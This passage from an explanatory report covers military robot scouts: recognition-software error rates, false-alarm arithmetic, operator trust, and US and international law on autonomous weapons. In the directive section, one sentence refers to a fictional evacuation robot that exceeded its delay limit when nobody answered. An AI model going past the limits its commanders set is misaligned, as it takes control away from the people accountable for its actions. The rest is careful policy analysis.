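A vest that vibrated on the same side as a hazard improved people's awareness without increasing their workload. A similar vest might alert a crew member looking at another screen to which robot needs help. It would first need to be tested in a moving armoured vehicle, where the whole seat vibrates.

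For the search before 5 a.m., the platoon leader could reasonably assign one soldier to the robots' routes and another to their reports, with a gunner for any armed robot. That is three people, compared with the eight needed at Fort Carson. The arrangement would work because the robots can wait under cover and nothing has to happen quickly. Once the crossing starts, all four robots may need attention at once. By then, the platoon leader should either have brought in more operators or have ordered the robots to stop searching and keep still, because a hidden robot that only watches the road needs much less help than a moving one.

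## How far a robot's reports can be trusted

The soldier who checks the robots' reports at the river needs to know how often those reports are wrong. A false report of a tank may waste shells or reveal the crossing, and a false report that the bank is empty may send the brigade into an ambush.

### From pixels to a label

A camera image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Engineers train recognition software on thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the objects, until the software can find similar patterns in new pictures. On a robot, it usually works in four steps:

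1. The software draws boxes around parts of the image that may contain an object.
2. It gives each box a score for every class in its training, such as "person", "truck" or "armoured vehicle".
3. It discards any box whose best score is below a threshold.
4. It links the boxes in successive images, so that one moving truck doesn't set off a new alert several times a second.

Crews should check the software's confidence scores against actual results before reading them as probabilities. If the software gives 100 objects a score of 0.9 and only 60 of them match their labels, the crew should treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance that the label is correct. The results of a check on a sunny range may not hold in a foggy wood, where the software can make more mistakes while giving equally high scores.

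Distance limits how well a robot can identify what it sees. Suppose the robot's camera takes pictures 1,280 pixels wide, and the vehicle in the tree line is 7 metres long and 800 metres away. With a 40-degree view, the vehicle is only about 15 pixels long, so it is hard to tell whether it is a tank or a tractor. With a 5-degree view, it is about 128 pixels long, but the camera covers only 70 metres of the bank at a time.

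Camouflage affects software much as it affects people. Nets and branches break up a vehicle's outline and leave the software fewer features to match. Fog, rain and mud on the lens blur the picture, and a low sun can put a vehicle in deep shadow. A thermal camera, which detects heat, works in the dark, but sun-warmed rocks can resemble an engine, and a tank that has stood all night with its engine off may barely show up.

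Decoys are harder to deal with, because the software may be right that the object is shaped like a tank. A sharper picture of a good inflatable tank could even raise the score. The crew needs other evidence, such as tracks in the mud or engine heat, which the enemy may have forgotten to fake.

Most recognition software can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so it can miss or mislabel unfamiliar vehicles. A tank with an anti-drone cage welded over it may score too low to trigger an alert. A farm machine that was not in the training pictures may be labeled as the class it most resembles.

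### The 2022 test at Aberdeen

In July 2022, three companies brought four-legged robots to a US Army test site at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. Actors walked, crouched, carried objects and got out of vehicles among mock buildings and along a grassy trail, while observers noted what the robots detected. Childers, Millemaci and colleagues (2022) call the companies A, B and C in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* to avoid revealing which robot did what.

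Company A's robot had trouble at the planned distance of 140 metres. At about 70 metres it detected a person on one type of run but only once in four attempts on another, so the testers moved it to about 40 metres. The software reported only objects that scored above 50 per cent, and one correct detection scored 51. The software consistently detected only one actor, who was about 1.88 metres tall and wore a light grey shirt. The observers suspected that it had a height threshold.

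Company B's robot did much better. At 140 metres, it detected people in the open almost as soon as they came into view. But it lost track of one person who walked into the grass and another who crouched in plain sight. It could follow the crouching person once the operator zoomed in. Among the buildings, its camera once locked onto a door instead of the person it was following. When that person came out from behind a building, the software gave them a new number, which can make one enemy appear as two on a map.

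Company C's robot had colour and thermal cameras. On several runs the thermal camera detected the person first, and on one the colour camera missed the person, perhaps because of the sun's position. But the thermal detections were less reliable overall. The software assumed an average human height of 6 feet, which made it worse at detecting people who were shorter or not standing upright. Detection also seemed to get worse when the robot moved and its cameras shook.

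Childers and colleagues concluded that the technology was good enough for limited surveillance and reconnaissance, but the test conditions were fairly favorable. The companies knew what each actor was about to do, and could aim and zoom their cameras beforehand. An enemy would be hiding, and most of the problems arose when actors crouched or were in shadow or long grass. The published results also give no false alarm rate, so a platoon leader couldn't use them to work out how many alerts to believe.

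Recognition software has improved since 2022, but it is hard to say by how much in the field. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army has tried such software with an operational unit and adapted it using soldiers' feedback. The Army trains it on pictures from a range of environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions, which is a sensible response to the kind of failures seen at Aberdeen. The article gives no accuracy figures, and a live flight test in Arizona is still to come. ExecutiveGov also reports that in August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory showed software that detects and tracks targets without an internet connection. This would help a robot whose link has failed, but there are no published results for it either. No army appears to have released error rates from the field for 2025 or 2026,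 perhaps because they would also be useful to an enemy.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if enemy vehicles are rare. In an invented example, the four robots examine 1,000 objects during a long search. Twenty are enemy vehicles, and the rest are tractors, wrecks, sheds and log piles. The software flags 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else:

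| | Enemy vehicles | Other objects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are right. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its software detects 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and ignores 95 per cent of other objects. Most alarms are still false because there are 49 harmless objects for every enemy vehicle.

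The same software would seem much better in a place full of enemy vehicles. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were enemy vehicles, it would produce 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A crew that got used to the robot there might trust it far too much on a quiet riverbank.

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms. Suppose that, with a higher threshold, the software finds 70 per cent of the 20 enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects. It produces 14 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. The crew sees far fewer alarms, and 59 per cent of them are right, but the software misses six enemy vehicles instead of two.

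### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can do better than a higher threshold, if it makes different mistakes. The table shows averages for the original 1,000 objects, with a second sensor that has the same error rates as the first:

| When the crew gets an alarm | Enemy vehicles found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor flags the object | 18 | 49 | 27% |
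| Both flag it, with independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |

If two sensors' errors are independent, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. The second sensor then wrongly confirms only 5 per cent of the first one's 49 false alarms, or about 2.5. If the second sensor runs the same software on the same picture, it repeats all 49, so its agreement raises confidence without making the report more reliable.

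Real sensors are somewhere in between. Two colour cameras often fail together because fog affects both. A thermal camera won't mistake a cold shed painted like a tank for a running vehicle, but both it and a colour camera may well mistake a tractor with a warm engine for a tank. A decoy with a heater inside could also fool both. A second robot looking from another side may help more than an extra camera on the first, because different branches block each robot's view.

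In the last row of the table, the crew gets an alarm whenever either sensor flags an object. The robots then miss almost nothing, but the crew has more than 100 alarms to check. A platoon leader could use this rule to decide where a robot should look again, and require both sensors to agree before anyone considers artillery.

The officer cadets who took part at Aberdeen wanted robots to take that second look by themselves. After a detection, a robot would plan its own route there, confirm what was there and take pictures. This would reduce the crew's work. But in this example, a scout that drives towards every alarm would make 49 pointless trips, and the enemy might notice any of them.

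### When a robot finds nothing

In the first table, 931 of the 933 objects without an alarm (99.8 per cent) are harmless. That figure is high mostly because enemy vehicles are rare. The software still missed one enemy vehicle in ten, and two undetected tanks could be enough to stop the crossing.

The reliability of a "clear" report depends on how well the robot could see. Suppose the platoon leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a vehicle is hidden in the tree line. If the robot would detect such a vehicle 90 per cent of the time and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If branches cut the robot's detection rate to 40 per cent, the chance falls only to about 21 per cent. The robot sends the same message in both cases, and the brigade could easily treat both as permission to cross.

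In the second case, 300 out of 1,000 such tree lines hide a vehicle, and the robot misses 180 of them. It correctly reports 665 of the 700 empty ones as clear. The platoon leader therefore gets 845 "clear" reports, and 180 of them are wrong.

Watching from the same ditch for another minute may not help, because the branches are still in the way. A second robot with an equally poor but independent view would lower the chance of a hidden vehicle to about 15 per cent. That may still be too high for a brigade about to cross a river.

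A robot should therefore never report just "clear". A more useful message would be "no vehicle detected in the eastern half of the tree line; branches hide about 60 per cent of that half; western half not searched." The software can work out which ground the camera has covered, but estimating how much the branches hide is harder, so testers would have to check that figure as well.

### Relying on a robot too much or too little

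Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, call relying too much on an unreliable machine misuse and failing to rely on a reliable one disuse. In the example, a crew that believed all 67 alarms would be wrong about 49 objects, while a crew that got tired of false alarms and switched the software off would lose 18 correct warnings. The sensible course is to look at the object after each alarm, since an alarm alone is not enough reason to fire.

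The soldiers at Fort Carson in 2020 mostly leaned towards disuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robots' operators rated their trust in their cameras and other awareness systems at an average of 26, according to Brewer and colleagues. The averages for the other three crew roles were between 43 and 52. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.6 and the gunners rated it at 3.5. These differences are uncertain, because only twelve soldiers took part and their answers varied widely.

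The trust that Brewer and colleagues describe as less than optimal in some soldiers may have been about right, because the equipment was new, many features were unfinished, and soldiers often couldn't see why something had failed. Without a measured failure rate for each system, nobody can tell whether a score of 26 was too low. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports that officials and sergeants gave the technology mostly positive reviews at the time. Those reviews don't necessarily conflict with low trust, since a soldier can think a robot is promising and still not want to depend on it yet.

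Crew members also seem to influence each other's trust in a robot. The gunners at Fort Carson rated the robots' self-driving poorly even though they didn't use it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. One operator's brief bad experience could therefore make a whole platoon distrust a robot that usually works, and an enthusiastic operator could make the platoon trust it more.

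Over-reliance is more likely when people are busy. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which people built pyramids with a robot, in tasks of varying complexity. They trusted the robot more when their mental load was high. Rewards were also higher when the load was high, so mental load may not be the only reason trust rose. This was a civilian laboratory task, but if the effect holds for scouts, crews would check labels least carefully just after the enemy appears.

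In the study that Hepworth and colleagues cite, the cadets who preferred directing machines may have been thinking about who should have authority. A cadet could prefer to direct even a robot that never made a mistake, so this preference is weak evidence about whether cadets would believe a robot's reports.

### What explanations can do

Designers often try to improve trust by having the robot explain itself. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model for this purpose. It divides what an operator should know about a machine into three levels:

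| Level | What the operator should understand | Example from the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the machine is doing and plans to do | "Watching a possible armoured vehicle. Moving along the hedge for a better view." |
| 2 | Why | "Branches hide most of the object. The hedge gives cover." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "The side of the object should be visible in three minutes. The label may stay uncertain." |

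Barnes and colleagues summarise an experiment by Mercado and others that tested the levels with a simplified system for defending a base. In each of 24 scenarios, software proposed two plans and recommended one. Other information showed that the recommended plan was right in 63 per cent of cases. When participants got level 2 information as well as level 1, they accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. Adding level 3 improved performance further. The extra information did not slow participants down or increase their workload.

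Showing uncertainty had mixed results. In a follow-up to that experiment, it helped people most in rejecting bad recommendations but did not significantly raise their trust ratings. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, it had no clear benefit. Higher trust is the wrong measure of success for showing uncertainty, because an honest display should sometimes make people trust a label less.

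In simulated convoy missions, short written explanations helped operators avoid accepting bad advice, but unnecessary details made their performance worse. A platoon leader with four robots would probably want one line about each, with the option to ask for more.

Explanations also can't make up for mistakes. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a study in which people watched simulated soldiers and a small robot go through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation. It always gave reasons for its actions, and in some trials it also shared the logic behind them.

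After seeing one error, participants rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no more. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they stayed less sure of their own judgement of the robot. Explaining more of the robot's reasoning increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Much of a scout's work is of this kind, so explanations may be more useful for robot scouts than the overall result suggests. The account doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the finding.

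A robot's plan is easier to explain than the label it gives an object. Planning software can compare two routes by time and fuel, and the operator can check the figures. Recognition software can highlight the part of a picture that most affected its score, but a highlighted patch of leaves doesn't show whether a tank is behind them. For labels, a record of how often the software was right in similar conditions would probably be more useful than an explanation.

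### When approving a picture is a real check

An operator who checks an alarm is in effect another sensor, so it matters whether the operator's errors are independent of the software's. Suppose an operator reviews the 67 alarms in the example, accepting nine in ten of the enemy vehicles and rejecting eight in ten of the false alarms. About 16 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 62 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. If the operator can reject only three in ten false alarms, because the picture contains the same features that caused the software's errors, about 34 false alarms remain and only 32 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct.

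This is the difficulty with cropped images like the one that the operator received in DARPA's October 2026 trial at Fort Knox. A crop that the software has labelled "armoured vehicle" contains little that the software hasn't already used. The operator may still recognise a tractor from long experience, but the label itself could make that less likely by suggesting what to see. To make the approval a real check, the operator would need:

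- the whole scene, and not just the object
- a few seconds of video or a view from another angle, to show movement and get past the branches
- the object's estimated position, with the possible error and the time of the picture
- the positions of friendly troops and any known civilians
- the software's record of correct and false alarms in similar conditions
- control of the camera, and the option to answer "I can't tell"

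An "I can't tell" option matters because a choice between only "approve" and "reject" forces an unsure operator to guess. If the operator chooses it, the robot could keep watching or request a second robot's view. The operator also needs enough time to review the report.

At Aberdeen, the displays fell short of this list. Company A's display showed a map and a small panel of alerts, but the observers wanted video and a way to replay each alert. Company B's black boxes and text blended into the background and made it unclear what the software had classified. On Company C's robot, some detections appeared on the programmer's screen but not on the one a soldier would use. Company C did let the user click on an alert, immediately or later, for more information, which Childers and colleagues considered useful.

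Better displays may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated ground robots that searched for yellow vehicles. The robots sometimes flagged the wrong object, and the participants had to correct them while counting people, bags and barrels in other pictures. Each participant completed two missions and reviewed the first with an experimenter before starting the second. One group used a replay that highlighted what the robots had detected and when they needed help, another watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only heard a description.

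All three groups improved, and their performance didn't differ significantly. The highlighted replay improved awareness most among people who had started with a poor grasp of the situation, but this didn't lead to clearly better results. Because every group had a review, some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Each mission had only four objects to judge, and a yellow car is much easier to recognise than a tank under branches, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes a crew would catch at the river.

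According to Military Times, the Army Research Laboratory's study of autonomous reconnaissance and screening also lists communications, mental load, and trust between soldiers and robots among the subjects that need more research. These problems are connected because a weak communications link leaves the operator with a smaller picture, and a tired operator is less likely to ask for a better one.

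*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes surveying soldiers before a mission about how far they trust the robots they will use, and teaching them how those robots make decisions. The paper predicts that this understanding will increase trust. But if a robot often misses crouching people, good teaching should reduce soldiers' trust in it, at least where people may be crouching.

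A survey can show that two soldiers disagree about a robot, but the platoon needs test results to tell which of them is right. A card could list how many hidden vehicles the software found and how many false alarms it raised in open fields, in woods, in fog and at night. Someone would have to repeat the tests after each software update, because a change that helps the robot find tanks in woods could also make it flag more tractors on roads.

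## What law and policy reserve for human decision

Crews can use test results to judge how far to rely on a robot's report, but the law partly determines what soldiers may then do with it. Robot scouts are an awkward case because most rules and negotiations about military robots concern autonomous weapons. An unarmed scout isn't a weapon, even though its report can lead to an artillery strike.

### From a report to artillery fire

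Suppose the brigade has begun to cross the river. At 5.10 a.m., an unarmed robot on the far bank sends the text "military truck beside barn" and a cropped picture. The brigade worries about trucks because they could carry ammunition to enemy mortars. This truck belongs to a farmer, who is loading it so his family can leave.

The law of war requires an army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties, known as distinction, proportionality and precaution, in detail. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties. The protocol places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they fall on people and not on the robot.

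Armies divide the work differently, but a strike on the truck might go like this:

| Step | Who acts | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot labels the truck | Software that a commander chose to use | None for the robot; the people who use the label must judge how reliable it is |
| A crew member checks the picture and passes on the report | Operator | Distinction: report what is visible and how certain it is |
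| The platoon asks for artillery | Platoon leader | Distinction and precaution: do what is feasible to verify that the truck is military |
| Staff choose the guns, shells and timing | Artillery officers | Precaution: choose means that reduce the danger to civilians |
| An officer approves the strike | Commander with authority over the guns | Proportionality: weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage |
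| The guns prepare to fire | Commander, observers and gun crews | Precaution: cancel or suspend the strike if the truck turns out to be civilian |

The robot's label helps with only part of this. Even if the truck did carry ammunition, the commander would have to consider who was in the farmhouse and how much losing one truck would hurt the enemy, and recognition software doesn't estimate either.

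A robot scout can also miss civilians, and an officer could easily read its report of "no people detected" as evidence that a strike would harm none. The robots in the Army's 2022 test at Aberdeen lost track of people who crouched or walked into long grass, and a family caught in a battle will probably be crouching or indoors. If the robot misses them, the strike may look proportionate when it isn't.

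How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. If the truck is parked and a second robot can look at it from the other side in two minutes, it is hard to justify firing without that second look. An armoured vehicle driving at soldiers in the ford leaves much less time. The duty to cancel continues until the guns fire, so somebody should keep watching the barn. If jamming cuts the robot's link at 5.12, the commander has only an old picture and won't see if children climb into the truck.

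None of these duties expressly requires a person to approve every shot, so governments have written their own policies on how much human involvement they want.

### What the US directive requires

The best-known of these policies is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth and colleagues). This definition includes an armed robot with a human on the loop.

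The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser requirement than keeping a human in the loop, though people often equate the two. A commander might study a road, conclude that no civilians will use it for the next hour, and switch on a gun that fires at armoured vehicles there. That commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, although nobody approves the individual shots. Whether the judgement was sufficient depends on the circumstances, since the directive sets no fixed level.

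Its more specific requirements concern design, testing and permission:

- Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions off.
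- The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and lawyers must review the weapon.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

The rule about time and area is stricter than the order given to the fictional evacuation robot, which exceeded its limit on delay when nobody answered. A weapon that exceeded its time or area limits because nobody answered would violate the directive.

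Some changes to an approved weapon, including substantial changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, require a new senior review. Engineers who retrain recognition software for each new region would therefore have to work out how large a change counts as substantial.

The directive treats similar scouts very differently:

| Version of the robot scout | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
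| --- | --- |
| Unarmed, and a soldier decides whether to call for artillery | Outside the directive |
| Armed, with software that aims only at targets a soldier has selected | Covered as semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Armed, and shoots down drones that attack it while a soldier supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| Armed, and selects and fires on vehicles along a road by itself | Autonomous; needs senior approval twice |
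| Unarmed, but its detections go straight to a gun that fires without approval | Unclear: the robot is an unarmed platform, but together they select and engage targets |

The self-defence exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a supervised scout could fire at an attacking drone but not at soldiers who came to capture the scout.

The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms makes sense for a robot that carries water, but it means that the scout software that mislabelled the farmer's truck may never face the tests required for weapons. CSIS proposes a wider definition that counts target-selecting software as a weapon system. That definition would clearly cover the last robot in the table, but it is harder to apply to the first, whose software only suggests what an object is, as a soldier with binoculars might. A narrower option would be to require weapon-standard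 testing for any software whose labels officers use to request fire, without calling the robot a weapon.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that tells lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover robot scouts, but a similar rule for them would let their recognition software into service with very little legal scrutiny.

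### Changes in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide.

The memorandum gives little indication of what a new version would require. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A soldier on the loop could satisfy that definition. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argued in July that the Pentagon's push for AI weapons had exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. As the title suggests, Tan favours updating the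 existing definitions over replacing them.

The Pentagon approved revised guidance on choosing military targets in April 2026 but didn't announce it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The guidance describes current practice as human in the loop, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

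A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to fire without individual approval. Even if the official described current practice accurately, the department could change that practice without breaking its own written policy, so the statement is a weak guarantee about robots that enter service in a few years.

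Written policy also has to reach the people who build the systems. For a review published on 14 October 2026, Congress's auditors at GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

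The answers about monitoring are worrying for scouts, even though the sample was only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding. Recognition software that worked on last year's trucks may fail when the enemy changes its camouflage or when farmers in a new region drive different trucks. Without monitoring, the failure might go unnoticed until it caused a wrong strike.

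### Four conditions for meaningful human control

People began to demand meaningful human control because they feared that autonomous weapons would roam large areas for long periods without a supervisor. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues draw on work by Ekelhof and Eklund to identify four conditions that existing definitions share. The example of the farmer's truck illustrates what each condition would require of a scout.

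Operators need enough training and experience to make informed decisions, and the system must give them clear and reliable information. The crew member who received a cropped image without the farmhouse lacked some of that information. Training might have helped them ask for the full scene.

A person must be able to change the system's settings, switch it off or prevent an attack on a particular target, and must have enough time to understand the situation first. For the truck, that time runs out when the guns fire. An officer who receives the picture 5 seconds before that can technically stop the attack, but has little chance of noticing that the truck belongs to a farmer.

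Engineers must design the system well and test it extensively so that it behaves predictably and reliably. If nobody has tested the software on local farm trucks, the platoon leader can't predict how it will label them, even with an overall accuracy figure from a training range.

Someone must be accountable for the system at every stage, from its first design until the army retires it. An investigator should be able to find out who accepted the software, who allowed officers to rely on its labels and who approved the strike.

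These conditions suit unarmed scouts better than the Pentagon's definition of a weapon does, because they cover the information a decision is based on. At the river, soldiers choose the target, load the shells and fire the artillery themselves, but their control over the strike is still poor if all they know about the target comes from a wrong label and a cropped picture.

None of the four conditions has a threshold, so two armies could both claim to give operators enough time even if one allows 5 seconds and the other 2 minutes. Meaningful human command, which Hepworth and colleagues prefer, also depends on well-tested machines and informed commanders, so it would have many of the same problems with the truck.

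A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American emphasis on judgement with the older demand for control, and allows the amount of each to vary. A commander could give a scout more freedom on an empty training range than beside an occupied farm. But the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and armies that want more autonomy will probably read it more loosely than the Red Cross does.

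### Where governments and the Red Cross stand

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government has also said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for using AI in defence, including lawfulness, accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but the principles don't specify who must approve a shot.

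China publicly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues note that its criteria for the ban were technologically and logically implausible. China described the banned weapons as ones that nobody could stop once they had started and that learned to act in ways beyond human expectations. Such a ban would not cover a scout that fired without approval but had a working off switch. China would give up very little under it, because few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off.

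Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Its position differs from China's in tone, but the two would probably affect a robot scout in much the same way. Both would allow a gun that fires without a human approving each shot, as long as its users obeyed the ordinary law of war.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants much firmer limits. It argues that armies can't easily predict or limit the effects of autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to protect civilians. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

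Under such a treaty, no army could let a robot scout fire at infantry on its own. The treaty might still allow the scout to shoot down an attacking drone, within limits on area and time. Vehicles are a harder case because they usually have people in them. A robot programmed to fire at trucks could kill a farmer driving one, even though its software doesn't target people. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to treat a truck with a driver the same way as an unoccupied drone.

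These limits would probably not apply to the unarmed scout either. The proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets, and a robot that only sends a report does neither. Anyone who acted on the report would still have the ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

### The November 2026 conference

Governments discussed the proposals in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the conference, the UN expert group agreed on possible elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it should be legally binding.

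Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

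Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Ukraine has ordered tens of thousands of ground robots, but people still control most of them remotely, so a ban on weapons that select their own targets would affect few of them today.

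The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

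The agreement is progress after more than a decade of talks, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. It doesn't change what an army may do with a robot scout in the meantime. A binding protocol would normally apply only to countries that joined it, and the three main opponents don't have to join.

### The responsibility gap

Many people who want a treaty worry that autonomous machines will leave nobody to blame for wrongful deaths. Writers on the subject call this the responsibility gap, or the accountability gap. The argument goes roughly as follows:

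1. When an army wrongly kills a civilian, someone should be held responsible.
2. It is fair to blame people only for things they could have foreseen and prevented.
3. An autonomous machine may do something that its engineers, commander and operator could not have foreseen or prevented.
4. Blaming or punishing the machine would be pointless.
5. Some wrongful deaths will therefore leave nobody whom it is fair to blame.

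Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always lies behind such a machine. This is a good answer to the claim that no people were involved, but a weaker answer to the argument above, which accepts that people made decisions and denies only that they could have foreseen the result. The reply is weaker here because identifying everyone who approved the robot doesn't show that any of them is at fault.

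A better reply is to question the third premise. Anyone who has read the software's test results can predict that it will mislabel some trucks, even if nobody can predict that it will mislabel this particular one. If the software flags 5 per cent of harmless objects, a commander who treats every alarm as a target has taken a foreseeable risk with civilians' lives. The same applies to a commander who uses untested software, because not knowing the error rate is a reason for more caution. A gap remains only where the kind of mistake was unforeseeable or everyone took reasonable care.

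Honest mistakes by human scouts leave such a gap too. A sergeant who misidentifies the truck after studying it carefully in poor light has probably not committed a war crime, since those crimes generally require more than an honest mistake. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe an investigation and compensation if it broke the law. "Someone should be held responsible" could therefore mean that a person goes to prison, an officer loses a command, or the government pays the family. The premise is much more convincing in the last two senses than in the first.

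### Who answers for the farmer's truck

Suppose the shells destroy the truck and kill the farmer. Who is at fault depends on facts that an investigator would have to establish.

The manufacturer may have known that the software often labels farm trucks as military at dawn, and left this out of the test results it gave the army. If so, the fault would lie mainly with the company and any official who accepted the results without asking for tests in poor light. The platoon leader and operator could reasonably say they had relied on false information.

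If the test results included a clear warning and the platoon leader ordered the crew to request fire on any truck the robot flagged, the leader's order would be the main fault, because the software would have performed as its tests predicted. The officer who approved the strike would also have to explain why the robot's label seemed sufficient.

In a third version, the operator had two minutes to study the full scene, including the farmhouse and a child's bicycle, but only glanced at the label and passed it on as confirmed. This looks like individual carelessness. But if the same operator had to check 40 pictures in those two minutes, at 3 seconds each, much of the blame would shift to whoever gave one soldier that much work.

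The hardest case is one in which everybody followed their instructions. The manufacturer met the army's specification, which didn't mention farm trucks. The testers used the vehicles available at their range. The platoon leader relied on the operator to catch mistakes, and the operator assumed the label was reliable because the army had approved the software. The commander saw a truck marked on the map as confirmed military. Each person had some reason to trust the others, and nobody checked whether the software could tell a farmer's truck from an army one.

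In this version, under the chain-of-decisions reply, five parties are involved and none is clearly guilty. The responsibility-gap argument doesn't fit the case well either, because the mistake was easy to foresee and a simple test would have revealed it. The fault is in how the army divided the work. It could fix this before the next mission by making one named officer responsible for testing the software against local civilian vehicles, and another for deciding which labels may support a request for fire.

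An investigator would also need records from the strike itself. If the log held only "target confirmed, 5.11 a.m.", the investigator could not tell the four versions apart. The system should keep the picture as the operator saw it, how long the operator spent on it, the software version and any other reports the commander had. The army would then have evidence for deciding whether to discipline a soldier, withdraw the software or rewrite the order.
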